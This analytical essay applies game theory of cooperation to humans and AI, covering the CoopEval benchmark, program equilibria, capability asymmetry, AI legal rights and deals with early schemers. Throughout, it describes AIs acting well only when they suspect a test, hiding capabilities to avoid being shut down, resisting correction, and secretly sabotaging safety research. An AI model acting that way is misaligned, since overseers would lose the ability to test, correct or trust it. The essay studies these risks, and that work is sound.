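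An agent that values cooperation is more reliable only when incentives don't support cooperation, and only if the gain from defecting is smaller than the value v it places on cooperating. If v is 5, the agent will cooperate in the last round when defecting would gain it 4, but not when defecting would gain it 100. When incentives do support cooperation, a calculating partner may be easier to rely on, because others need to understand only its payoffs and not its character.

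The most direct test is therefore to offer an agent increasing gains for defecting in a final round that nobody else will learn about. The second term disappears in that round, so the largest gain the agent refuses gives a lower limit for v. This holds only if the agent understands that defecting earns more, and the gain matters to it or to its principal, the person or company it works for. A good test would also include rounds in which cooperating helps nobody, to rule out habit. The last-round tests of current models meet only some of these conditions.

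The agent must also believe that the situation is real. If it suspects a test, the round isn't really its last, because the testers will decide what happens to it afterwards. A strategic agent then has good reason to cooperate, just as Row imitates Tit for Tat in the model by Kreps and colleagues. A betrayal in such a test shows that the agent's v was too small, but cooperation is much harder to interpret because it may be strategic.

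OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes how this problem grows as models get better at spotting artificial details that earlier models missed. But models that often reasoned about what a test was for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one might expect. The tests were still useful for ranking models, because those that did better in them also tended to do better in real use. OpenAI also monitors models at work and uses other AI agents to search for situations in which a model misbehaves, adjusting each attempt in response to the last. This makes it more likely to find rare failures, though finding none doesn't prove there are none.

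The largest temptations are the hardest to test. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI really could succeed if it went rogue. An agent's values matter most in these situations, but a developer cannot safely create one as a test. A fake version is safe, but it works only if the AI believes it is real. Evidence about how an AI would act on dangerous inputs therefore has to come mostly from its behavior in safer situations, so it matters a great deal how far trained values carry over.

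Developers can also try to read an agent's disposition directly, which in Gauthier's terms raises p and lowers q. Until recently they could do much of this by reading a model's written reasoning, but that reasoning is becoming less informative. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team is therefore working on methods that inspect a model's internal activity instead.

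## What can hold cooperation together when repetition is not enough?

When partners cannot tell whether an agent is disposed to cooperate, they can still try to change what it earns by defecting. A promise to cooperate does not change the payoffs, so an agent that cares only about its own payoff has no reason to keep it. Contracts, mediators, reputation and verifiable commitments all make defection less profitable, but each relies on something that repetition does not, such as a court or an honest record.

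### Contracts

Suppose Ann and Bob sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other 3 points. The payoffs to the player choosing a row become:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| **Defect** | 5 − 3 = 2 | 1 − 3 + 3 = 1 |

Each player now earns more by cooperating than by defecting, whatever the other does, even if the two never meet again. Since both cooperate, neither has to pay. The payment for defecting must be larger than both T − R and P − S, so here it must be more than 2 points. With a payment of 1.5, defecting against a cooperator would still earn 3.5 points, compared with 3 for cooperating.

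If either player refuses to sign the agreement, both play the original game, where they defect and earn 1 each. Each player therefore gains by signing if the other signs. But mutual refusal is also an equilibrium, because the agreement has no effect with only one signature.

A contract needs an enforcer who can see what the players did and collect the payment. Without one, the promise to pay is as weak as the promise to cooperate. The penalty also has to grow with the gain from defecting. If a single betrayal would earn a company a billion dollars, a court that can collect only a hundred million will not deter it. And some losses, such as that of an object with personal value, are hard to compensate with money.

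### Mediators

Players can instead delegate their decision to a mediator that has published its plan. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. If Bob delegates, Ann earns 3 by delegating too, 1 by defecting herself and 0 by cooperating. If Bob does not delegate, Ann earns the same by delegating as by defecting. So delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better when the partner also delegates.

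The rule for lone delegators matters. If the mediator cooperated on their behalf, Ann could let Bob delegate, defect against him and collect 5.

A mediator works without payments, but the players have to give up control of their moves and trust it to follow its plan. A corrupt mediator could cooperate for Bob and defect for Ann.

### Reputation

Reputation punishes a defector later, when other people refuse to help. Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2024), in *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity*, compared this with direct reciprocity in a population of n players who meet in random pairs. Cooperating costs a player c and gives its partner b. Direct reciprocity can sustain full cooperation only if δ is above c/b. For indirect reciprocity the condition is

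δ > c / [b + (n − 2)((1 − 2ε)b − c)],

where ε is the chance that an onlooker mistakes cooperation for defection, or the reverse.

Suppose there are 50 players and b is 1.5 times c. Direct reciprocity then needs a δ above 67%. Indirect reciprocity can work with a much lower δ, because a defector loses the help of everyone who was watching. It needs about 4% if onlookers make mistakes 1% of the time, and 26% if they make mistakes 15% of the time. If the error rate is above about 17%, reputation cannot sustain full cooperation at any δ. Reputation can therefore support cooperation between near-strangers, but only if onlookers are fairly accurate.

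Pal and colleagues found a similar contrast in evolutionary simulations. Players adopted cooperative strategies only under indirect reciprocity when δ was 0.5, but direct reciprocity produced more cooperation when δ was 0.99.

Onlookers in this model judge an act without considering whom it affected, so they penalize people who refuse to help cheats. Suppose Dan cheats everyone and Cara refuses to help him. Onlookers who record only that Cara defected will refuse to help her, and may then lose their own reputations. Cara can protect her reputation only by helping Dan, so cheats go unpunished. Onlookers can tell a justified refusal from a selfish one only if they know who was refused and what reputation that person had.

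Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa identified eight rules of judgement, known as the "leading eight", that make this distinction and can sustain nearly full cooperation. Under all of them, a player in good standing loses it by refusing to help another good player, but not by refusing a bad one. A bad player can recover by helping a good one. Under four of the eight, a good player also loses its standing by helping a bad one.

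Researchers had mostly tested such rules one by one, or assumed that mistakes were extremely rare. In *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) worked out exactly which rules are evolutionarily stable at any error rate. They calculated how much future help a good reputation brings, then checked whether following the rule is the best choice for every combination of reputations.

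The calculation is short for Stern Judging, one of the leading eight. Players are equally likely to give or receive in each round, so on average a player receives once before it next gives and the community reassesses it. A good reputation is therefore worth b. If the community records the wrong verdict with probability μ, helping a good player raises the chance of a good reputation from μ to 1 − μ, so helping pays when

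(1 − 2μ)b > c.

When b is 1.5 times c, the rule tolerates errors in up to one verdict in six. The formula from Pal and colleagues approaches the same limit in a large population.

Glynatsi and colleagues assume that everyone agrees on each player's reputation. If Ann thinks Dan is a cheat and Bob does not, Bob will see Ann's refusal to help Dan as selfish, and that mistake can lead him into a dispute with someone else. Their result shows what an honest, shared record can achieve, but not whether people who each keep their own records would do as well. A shared record can also fail if players can falsify it or start again under a new name.

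### Six models under the same rules

*CoopEval* tested repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts on six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The prompts gave the actions neutral labels and told each model to maximise its own points. Models in the repetition and reputation games could see the last three rounds, and δ was 0.8, high enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium in every game. The six models made more than 50,000 decisions.

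The games included the Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player public goods game. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the proceeds. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2 and the other earns that price minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other slightly.

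The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates fully. The last column gives the average after simulated selection for higher payoffs.

| Support | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust game | All four | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
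| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation (partner's record) | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | not tested |
| Reputation (also earlier partners' records) | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | not tested |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Repetition sustained cooperation well in the Prisoner's Dilemma but poorly in the three-player public goods game, where a player can punish a free rider only by hurting the third player too. Contracts largely solved that problem, because a payment can target whoever defects.

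The models had to design the contracts and mediators themselves. Each proposed one, all voted, and they played under the winner. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as free-riding whatever the others did. The group often needed only one good proposal. Mediators did less well partly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to them. GPT-4o sometimes identified one action as best but still chose at random, to "stay unpredictable".

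A contract can also redistribute the gains. Under contracts, the two versions of Gemini averaged 1.06 and 1.14, more than full cooperation would have given them, while Claude averaged 0.56. In the public goods game, Claude averaged less than it would have if everyone had defected, though its results varied greatly between runs. *CoopEval* describes Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in these games.

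The models mostly explained their choices by citing their own payoffs and what a rational opponent would do. This cooperation is strategic, so it should last only as long as the support does. It also means that these supports can work on agents that don't value cooperation.

### Why selection helped

The simulated selection began with equal numbers of the six models. Over 1,000 steps, models that earned more became more common. With nothing to support cooperation, defectors earned more, so selection removed what little there was.

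The supports reverse that advantage. A defector in a repeated game loses its partner's cooperation, a player who refuses a well-designed mediator misses the reward for mutual cooperation, and a player who breaks a good contract loses more than it gained by breaking it. Models that handled the supports badly therefore became rarer, and the others met better partners. In one public goods simulation with contracts, Qwen started with the second-highest earnings and finished with the second-lowest. A program called Harrington declined in the same way in Axelrod's earlier simulation.

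However, this simulation, like Axelrod's, could not produce new agents, such as one designed to exploit the winners or one that was slightly too forgiving. *CoopEval* did not run the simulation for reputation, because partners changed every round and the paper could not calculate what each model would earn against each other model.

### Why reputation did badly

*CoopEval* includes a proof that reputation can sustain cooperation just as the other supports can, so reputation's poor results came from how the models played. In the first round of the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, every model except the two versions of Gemini free-rode or undercut between half and all of the time, so their next partners saw a record of defection.

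The models also cooperated less with players who had cooperated in the previous round than with players who had no record, which gives players little reason to keep a good record. Against players who had defected in the previous round, the models defected 80% to 100% of the time.

In theory, a player needs to know about a partner's earlier partners to judge whether a defection was justified, but the models did slightly worse when they had this information. They may have struggled with long, nested histories. They also lacked some of the evidence they needed, because the record was cut off after three rounds and the rule used in the proof requires the full record.

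The models also did not respond to δ as the theory predicts. A longer future should make a reputation more valuable, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma with only the partner's record, average payoffs fell from 1.54 to 1.32 points as δ rose from 0.7 to 0.9, where full cooperation paid 2 points. These results give reason to doubt that current models can work out a fair rule for themselves from a list of past transactions. A system that labels players good or bad according to a fixed rule might do much better, but *CoopEval* did not test one.

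### Programs that read each other

A commitment can support cooperation in a single meeting if the other side can check it before acting. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz formalised this idea as program equilibrium. Each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then chooses a move.

The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each earns 3. If one player switches to any other program, the other player's program defects and the player who switched earns at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for such programs, so unfair outcomes can be equilibria here too.

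This solution is very fragile. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that if two groups wrote slightly different versions of the program, the two versions would defect against each other. According to *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), writing one in C++ and the other in Python would be enough.

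One approach is a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. A result in logic called Löb's theorem keeps two such programs from waiting for each other forever. The theorem is that a system that can prove "if X is provable, then X is true" can also prove X. Let X be the statement that both programs cooperate. If X is provable, each program will find the proof and cooperate, which makes X true. The programs can prove this if-then statement from each other's code, so they can also prove X, and both cooperate. The 2016 paper extended the approach to programs with limited computing power. The approach is still hard to use with AI models, because it may be impossible in practice to prove anything about what a large neural network will do.

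Another approach is for a program to run its opponent's program instead of reasoning about it. Caspar Oesterheld's version cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the opponent and copies the simulated move. The simulated opponent may start a simulation in turn, but the chain ends when one of the programs cooperates immediately. With ε at 5%, the chain is about 20 programs long on average. A program that always defects averages only 1.2 points against this one, compared with 3 for cooperating. The simulations act as imaginary earlier rounds, so reciprocity can work in a single meeting.

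The method can fail with three players. If each program simulates both of the others, each simulation starts 1.9 more on average at the same ε, and their number can grow without end. If each program simulates only one of the others, chosen at random, it may lack the information to determine whom to punish. It may detect that a player defected but not whether that player was punishing the third. Onlookers face the same problem in judging Cara.

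Cooper and colleagues solved this by giving the programs a shared source of random numbers, which sets how deep the simulations go and lets each program see what all the players did at earlier steps. They proved a folk theorem for these programs too, for any number of players, and showed that without shared random numbers, no program based on simulation can achieve everything in Tennenholtz's theorem.

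The repairs work fairly well together. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that Oesterheld's program and the basic proof-based programs cooperate with each other, so players can cooperate without all choosing the same repair.

All of these programs need access to the opponent's code and a guarantee that the opponent will run that code. A company may not want to give a rival a working copy of its AI. Simulation also requires that the simulated agent cannot tell it is being simulated. Otherwise it could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game, just as an AI might behave well only when it suspects a test.

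### When commitments collide

Commitments can also make conflict worse. DiGiovanni gives an example in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published in April 2026 by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies worst-case risks from AI. Two AIs are competing for a resource, and each can build a successor that will demand 60% of it whatever happens. If neither can immediately check what the other has done, both may lock in the demand and discover too late that the demands are incompatible.

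Each AI could instead promise to back down if the other had already made an incompatible demand. But the other AI could exploit this by demanding more, so each may prefer a commitment without that exception. This differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma because each side would rather give way than fight, but they may still fight if both expect the other to give way.

As a remedy, DiGiovanni proposes a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how the parties bargain that leaves each at least as well off, however they would otherwise have bargained. *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) developed the idea for people who send representatives to negotiate for them. The main appeal is that the parties don't have to agree on a fair division first.

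In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) give the example of two countries disputing a seaway opened by melting ice. Each can assert its claim by making an announcement or by sending its navy. If both make announcements, they share control and each gets a payoff of 2. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send their navies, they fight and get −10 each.

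Before choosing, the countries agree to write their moves on paper instead of carrying them out. They then follow the lottery they agreed on for that combination of moves. The lotteries include more profitable arrangements in which both claim the whole seaway, which neither would risk alone.

| Moves on paper | Original payoffs | Payoffs with the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
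| One sends its navy | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both send navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Every new payoff is 0.6 times the old one plus 2, so the countries face the same strategic choice as before and can reasonably be expected to make the same moves. Whatever they choose, neither is worse off. If both write down their navies, they toss a coin between fighting and sharing control, which halves the chance of war. (The paper prints −5.5 for this outcome, but its own conversion rule gives −4.)

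A court or other observers could check that the countries carry out the result without knowing what anyone wants. Oesterheld and Conitzer's original scheme changes the representatives' goals, so the other side has to be able to verify their actual goals. That might be possible for some AI systems, but it is very difficult for human negotiators.

For the two AIs with incompatible demands, DiGiovanni suggests simulated conflict. Both keep demanding 60%, but if bargaining fails, they accept the result of a simulated war. Suppose the resource is worth 100, a real war would destroy half of it, and each side is equally likely to win. Each expects 25 from a real war and 50 from a simulated one. Another proposal is to give a successor AI a surrogate goal, something harmless that it cares about slightly more than its original goal. Opponents have a reason to threaten the surrogate goal instead, so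 carrying out the threat does less damage.

Agents may still refuse to join the scheme. If conflict becomes less harmful, a party has less reason to moderate its demands and might ask for 80% instead of 60%. DiGiovanni therefore argues that an agent's demands should be the same as if the other side had not joined. But the other side then has to verify what the agent would have demanded in that case. The parties may also prefer different safe Pareto improvements, which recreates the bargaining problem. And a side that expects to lose the simulated war needs some reason to honour the result, so the scheme still depends on enforcement or a binding commitment.

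Developers could also rule out this remedy by accident. DiGiovanni worries that a strict ban on an AI changing its values without human approval would prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal if it could no longer reach any humans. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for that case and thinks it would add very little risk. That seems optimistic, because the AI would have to judge whether the exception applied when nobody could correct it.

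## What happens to cooperation when one side becomes far more powerful?

Contracts, reputations and threats of retaliation restrain an agent only while someone has leverage over it, meaning the ability to withhold something it needs or otherwise make it worse off. Two Tit for Tat players have equal leverage because each needs the other's cooperation. But Trivers doubted that reciprocity would develop where one animal can take what it wants from another. Still, some very unequal partners cooperate for a long time, and biologists can partly explain why.

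### Sanctions between unequal partners

Legumes such as soybeans and peas house bacteria called rhizobia in small root swellings, or nodules. The bacteria "fix" nitrogen, turning nitrogen gas into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them in return. Fixing nitrogen uses energy that a bacterium could spend on reproducing, and it benefits every competing bacterium on the same plant. A strain that fixes no nitrogen should therefore spread, like a free rider in a public goods game.

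Kiers, Rousseau and colleagues (2003), in *Host sanctions and the legume–rhizobium mutualism*, tested whether soybeans penalize bacteria that stop supplying nitrogen. They replaced the air around whole plants, half of a root system or single nodules with a mixture of argon and oxygen, so that a normally cooperative strain had no nitrogen to fix. The bacteria's reproductive success fell by about half. The plants seemed to be supplying less oxygen to the unproductive nodules. Since the experimenters had stopped a cooperative strain from cooperating, the result can't be due to cheating strains being worse at reproducing.

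Sanctions differ from partner choice, in which a plant forms nodules mainly with certain strains. Choice alone is a weak defence, according to *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula*, because bacteria that fix no nitrogen can acquire the genes for the signals that let them in, and good partners can later lose the ability to fix nitrogen. The plant takes months or years to reproduce while the bacteria can divide within hours, so cheats are much more likely to evolve among the bacteria. The plant can still control the bacteria because it supplies what they live on.

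In *Sanctions and mutualism stability*, West, Kiers and colleagues used a model to show that sanctions can also benefit the plant that imposes them. Cutting off a poor nodule frees resources for better ones. A Tit for Tat player, by contrast, may lose more by retaliating than by ignoring a defection.

Legumes have imperfect control over their rhizobia. Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026), in *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, found that peas sanction whole nodules rather than single cells, so a cheat could escape by sharing a nodule with a productive strain. *Mixed Nodule Infection in Sinorhizobium meliloti–Medicago sativa Symbiosis* reports that between 27% and 100% of nodules in experiments with alfalfa contained more than one strain, and that in some of them the poor partner did well. Biologists also disagree about how far legumes actively penalise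 bad partners, which the review *Determinants of Host Range Specificity in Legume-Rhizobia Symbiosis* describes as unclear.

The weaker side loses its leverage when the stronger side no longer needs it. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, gives the example of *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lost its mitochondria, the structures that supply energy in most complex cells, after it acquired another way to do one of their essential jobs. Similarly, most of the horse and mule population in the United States disappeared once tractors and motor vehicles could do the animals' work.

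Mitochondria have lasted in most complex cells, but they depend on the host because most of their genes have moved into its nucleus. Domestic animals also depend on their owners for care and reproduction. These are poor models for people who hope to remain AI's partners, since humans would be the dependent side.

### Why a growing power cannot promise to keep today's terms

Even when both sides still need each other, a shift in power can start a fight that neither wants. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that rational opponents who could both avoid the losses of fighting by settling may still fail to do so because they hide information about their strength, want something they can't divide, or can't commit to the settlement. Robert Powell analyzed the commitment problem further in 2006.

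Suppose an older power and a rising power divide 100 units a year for two years. A war would destroy a fifth of each remaining year's units, and the winner would take the rest. The older power would have a 90% chance of winning this year but only a 10% chance next year. If it fights now, it expects to get 90% of the 160 units left, or 144.

Suppose an older power and a rising rival have 100 units to divide this year and another 100 next year. If the older power attacks now, the war destroys 40 units, and the older power can expect 144 of the remaining 160. If it waits, it can get at most 128, made up of all 100 units this year and 28 next year, when the rival could expect 72 from a war and won't accept less. The older power therefore attacks. Both would be better off if the rival promised it 150 units over the two years and kept the promise, since the rival would get 50 instead of an expected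 16. But the rival would have to hand over at least 50 units next year, when it could do better by fighting, so the older power has no reason to believe the promise.

Historians have explained the Peloponnesian War and the First World War as attempts to stop a rival before it became too strong, though the second case is disputed. The same logic could apply to humans and AI. People who expect an AI to become stronger than they are have a reason to shut it down early, and an AI that expects to be shut down has a reason to resist or to hide what it can do.

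### When an AI gains from keeping humans well off

Unlike most work on conflict, Mohseni's model is about whether humans who reach a peaceful bargain with AI end up better off than they were before AI. Bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point, which is what it would get if bargaining failed. For humans, this may be worse than life before AI, because they could lose a war or an AI might outbid them for land, energy and materials. A peaceful bargain could therefore still leave them worse off.

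The model divides one unit of resources, with a share x going to humans and the rest to the AI. Human welfare is 1 − e^(−sx), where s is how productively humans can use resources. Before AI, humans have all the resources and s is 1. If AI raises s to 4, humans need only a quarter of the resources to be as well off as before. Mohseni calls this break-even share x_h, and with this welfare function it equals 1/s.

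The AI's capability, κ, is how much of its own goal it achieves per unit of resources. It is fully productive only if humans get at least a share x̄, which sustains their labour, institutions and infrastructure. Otherwise its productivity falls to a fraction θ of its full level. θ measures the AI's independence from humans, and ranges from 0, where it can do nothing without them, to 1, where it doesn't need them. The AI's alignment, α, is the weight, from 0 to 1, that it gives to human welfare compared with its own goal.

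Consider an AI with no alignment (α = 0). If it pays humans enough to keep their contribution, it gets κ(1 − x). If it takes everything and works alone, it gets κθ. It therefore gains from paying them only if x is below 1 − θ. Humans gain only if x is above x_h, and their contribution requires at least x̄, so exchange can leave both sides better off only if

θ < 1 − max(x_h, x̄).

If humans need a quarter of the resources (x_h = 1/4) and x̄ is smaller, a bargain is possible only when θ is below 3/4. At θ = 0.6, the AI would give up as much as 40% of the resources to keep human help, which is more than humans need. At θ = 0.8, it would give up at most 20%, which is too little. The AI's capability cancels out of this condition, so in this model a highly capable AI that still depends on human-run power stations and chip factories is a safer partner than a less capable AI that doesn't need them.

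Humans may also be able to damage the AI if bargaining fails. If that damage is a fraction γ of the AI's full potential output, the most the AI will give up rises to 1 − θ + γ. Against a fully independent AI, humans would then need to be able to destroy more than a quarter of its potential output. The same amount of damage becomes a smaller fraction as the AI grows. Damage of 30 units is 30% of an output of 100 but only 3% of an output of 1,000. A peace that rests only on this threat isn't mutualism, because the AI would do better if humans did not exist.

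Meeting the condition makes a good bargain possible but doesn't guarantee one. An AI with strong bargaining power may pay humans just enough to keep them working, which can be less than they had before. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of parameters and found that the condition held in 62%, but an AI with no alignment left humans better off in only 37%. In an example where AI makes resources three times as productive, exchange could in principle work until θ reaches 2/3, but it stops working at about 0.34 because the AI's bargaining power is also rising.

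AIs competing for human help bid the human share up to 1 − θ, but this limit falls to zero as the AIs become independent of humans. If several identical human groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets only its disagreement payoff. Leverage therefore belongs to whoever controls something the AI cannot get elsewhere, such as the supply of advanced chips. That may be a very small group, and everyone else then depends on how it treats them.

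### How much alignment would be enough?

Once an AI is fully independent, it will leave humans as well off as before only if it cares about them. Giving them the share x_h means giving up κx_h of its own goal. Mohseni shows that the AI's alignment must be at least

α = κx_h / (κx_h + b),

where b is human welfare before AI, about 0.63 in the model. If the AI can dictate terms, the requirement is somewhat higher. The table gives both figures for x_h = 1/4.

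| AI capability (κ) | Minimum under any bargain | If the AI dictates terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 40% |
| 10 | 80% | 87% |
| 100 | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 99.9% |

The percentages have no meaning outside the model because they depend on the model's units for the two payoffs. The rise towards 100% depends on Mohseni's assumption of "insatiable goals": as the AI becomes more capable, extra resources become more and more valuable to it compared with their value to humans.

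With that assumption, about 42% of Mohseni's parameter combinations required an alignment of at least 90%, compared with none without it. Even an AI with an open-ended goal would need less alignment if it made resources more productive for humans as fast as it became more capable. If s and κ were always equal, the requirement for an AI that dictates terms would stay at 73%. Mohseni replies that technology can reduce people's need for land, food and energy only up to a point, while an open-ended goal can use any amount of them.

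The AI may also have learned to care about something that only roughly tracks human welfare, such as a measure used in training. If only half the weight on that measure reflects real welfare, an AI with 90% nominal alignment behaves like one with 82%.

For the rest of the argument, Mohseni also assumes, without deriving it, that more capable AIs will depend less on humans, have more bargaining power and be harder to hurt. AIs seem likely to depend less on humans if robots can eventually build and run the whole supply chain for computing, but this isn't certain, since new tasks for humans might keep appearing.

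### Keeping an aligned population aligned

An aligned AI also has to survive competition from other AIs. Suppose aligned variants leave a share x_a of their resources to humans, misaligned ones leave nothing, and variants that keep more resources spread faster. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability q and remove a fraction σ of its resources. Misaligned variants then spread whenever

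σq < x_a.

If aligned AIs leave humans 25% of their resources, and monitors catch half of the misaligned AIs and take 40% of their resources, the expected penalty for misalignment is 20%. That is less than the 25% that aligned AIs give up, so misalignment spreads. If monitors take 60% instead, the expected penalty rises to 30%, and misaligned variants die out. Legumes face the same problem with bacteria. Humans are in the legume's position for now because they control the computers that AIs run on.

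Stopping misaligned variants from spreading is harder if the monitors are AIs from the same population, because monitoring weakens as misalignment spreads. If the expected penalty is 30% when all the monitors are aligned, misaligned variants die out when they make up less than about 17% of the population and take over when they make up more.

Mohseni counts any loss as a sanction, including a developer retiring a model or customers abandoning it. Today developers decide which models to copy, so selection can favour alignment as long as developers can recognise it. The result would be most worrying if AIs could acquire resources and copy themselves without anyone's approval.

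Humans could also halt development before an AI becomes independent. In Mohseni's version of the commitment problem, they halt when they expect the later bargain to be worse for them than stopping. The halt is wasteful if some other division would have made both sides better off. In one example, humans halted wastefully in 65% of possible futures when the AI had no alignment and in 86% when its alignment was 80%. Partial alignment made wasteful halts more common because it gave humans a better deal at the start, so they had more to lose by continuing. Wasteful halts disappeared only when alignment passed about 99.5%.

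The threat of a halt can also backfire. Suppose humans would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable. If such AIs are not too common and lose little by hiding their abilities, every highly capable AI in the model hides them. Even aligned AIs do this if they value continuing to run, so the fact that an AI hid its capability is not evidence about its goals.

### Could trade and legal rights prevent a fight?

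Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, are more hopeful about exchange. They consider AIs with goals that conflict with ours and roughly human-level abilities, which stand some chance of escaping human control but would run a real risk by trying. Under current law an AI is property, so its owner can delete or retrain it at will. Salib and Goldstein argue that this puts the two sides in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, with the AI's payoff listed first:

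| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

An attack here means any attempt to permanently disempower the other side, including shutting an AI down or retraining it. Threatening the AI with legal penalties does little to deter it from attacking, because it already expects to be shut down or retrained.

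A right not to be deleted might help, but only for some payoffs. With the figures above, humans could exploit an AI but leave it with 1,500. The AI would then do better by obeying than by fighting, and humans would keep 3,500, more than they would get by leaving it alone. If a one-sided attack earned 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such transfer could satisfy both sides. Humans would also always have a reason to revoke the right, because whatever the AI keeps comes out of their share.

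A contract not to attack wouldn't work either, because if one side broke it and won, there might be no court left to hear the case. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. An AI could design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce a deal of that size. If each trade earns both sides 3 points, after 1,667 trades each side has earned more than the 5,000 available from a successful attack.

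The calculation assumes that the relationship is certain to last. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just raise the number of trades required, but it can also mean that no number of trades is enough. With a continuation probability of δ, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At δ = 0.999, it is worth only 3,000. These figures are illustrative, and larger trades would lower the threshold, but trade has to be very valuable or very likely to continue to compete with taking everything.

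Salib and Goldstein also accept that mutual attack remains an equilibrium. Suppose each side must choose between attacking at once and trading throughout. A side needs to be about 99.9% sure that the other will trade if trade will earn just over 5,000, but only about 17% sure if it will earn 10,000. They think legal rights would help by showing that humans intend to trade.

Studies of human societies suggest that trade can promote peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace. In these cases, though, neither community could do all of the other's work more cheaply itself.

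Salib and Goldstein use comparative advantage to argue that humans could still have something to sell to far more powerful AIs. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she does better by paying an accountant $300 and spending the time on clients. An AI might likewise pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the job better, because its computing power is worth more on other tasks. This works only if humans don't use up whatever the AI is short of. People don't need advanced chips to live, but they do need energy. Salib and Goldstein concede that if energy is the bottleneck, the AI's incentive is to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

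Mohseni's condition also requires human work to be valuable enough that the AI would leave humans the resources to live as well as before. Suppose that, with all the resources, the AI could produce 95% as much without human work as with it, so that θ is 0.95. The AI would then give up at most 5% of the resources in exchange for human work. Humans could live as well as before on that share only if AI had made resources more than 20 times as productive for them. That may well happen, but comparative advantage doesn't guarantee it.

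Salib and Goldstein's proposal therefore seems most useful while AIs still need people. They set aside AIs that could reliably overpower humanity. They also oppose giving AIs rights to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private, because these rights could quickly upset the balance of power.

### Would an independent AI have a reason to harm anyone?

Matthew Barnett argued in *Consider Granting AIs Freedom* (2024) that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. It could leave people alone because it wouldn't have to worry about what they will do, as an AI that depends on them would. If its goals are limited, meeting human needs might use only a tiny part of a much larger economy.

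Mohseni accepts much of this. If the AI can get everything it wants without taking anything humans have, failed bargaining ends the partnership but leaves nobody worse off. The argument fails if the AI wants the land, energy or materials that humans use, as an AI with insatiable goals would. Barnett's case is therefore strongest when the AI's goals don't require taking what humans have, which is also when Mohseni's requirement of near-perfect alignment is hardest to defend. They disagree mostly about what future AIs will want.

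People may value the ability to correct an AI as well as their standard of living. An AI with even a modest goal has a reason to resist correction, since correction could stop it from achieving that goal. Mohseni shows that if people value this ability, some alignment is necessary even when the AI's goals are not insatiable. This seems right, and it matters because a comfortable life that depends entirely on an AI's indifference would be hard to rely on.

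### Deals made before the balance shifts

A side that expects to lose its leverage has reason to bargain early. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes deals with misaligned AIs that behave well to avoid detection while secretly pursuing other goals. An early schemer is too weak to have much chance of taking over, and more capable successors, perhaps with quite different goals, will soon replace it. Under the proposal, developers would offer it a donation to a foundation that would further its interests. In return, the AI would reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research and report security flaws or secret signals between AIs.

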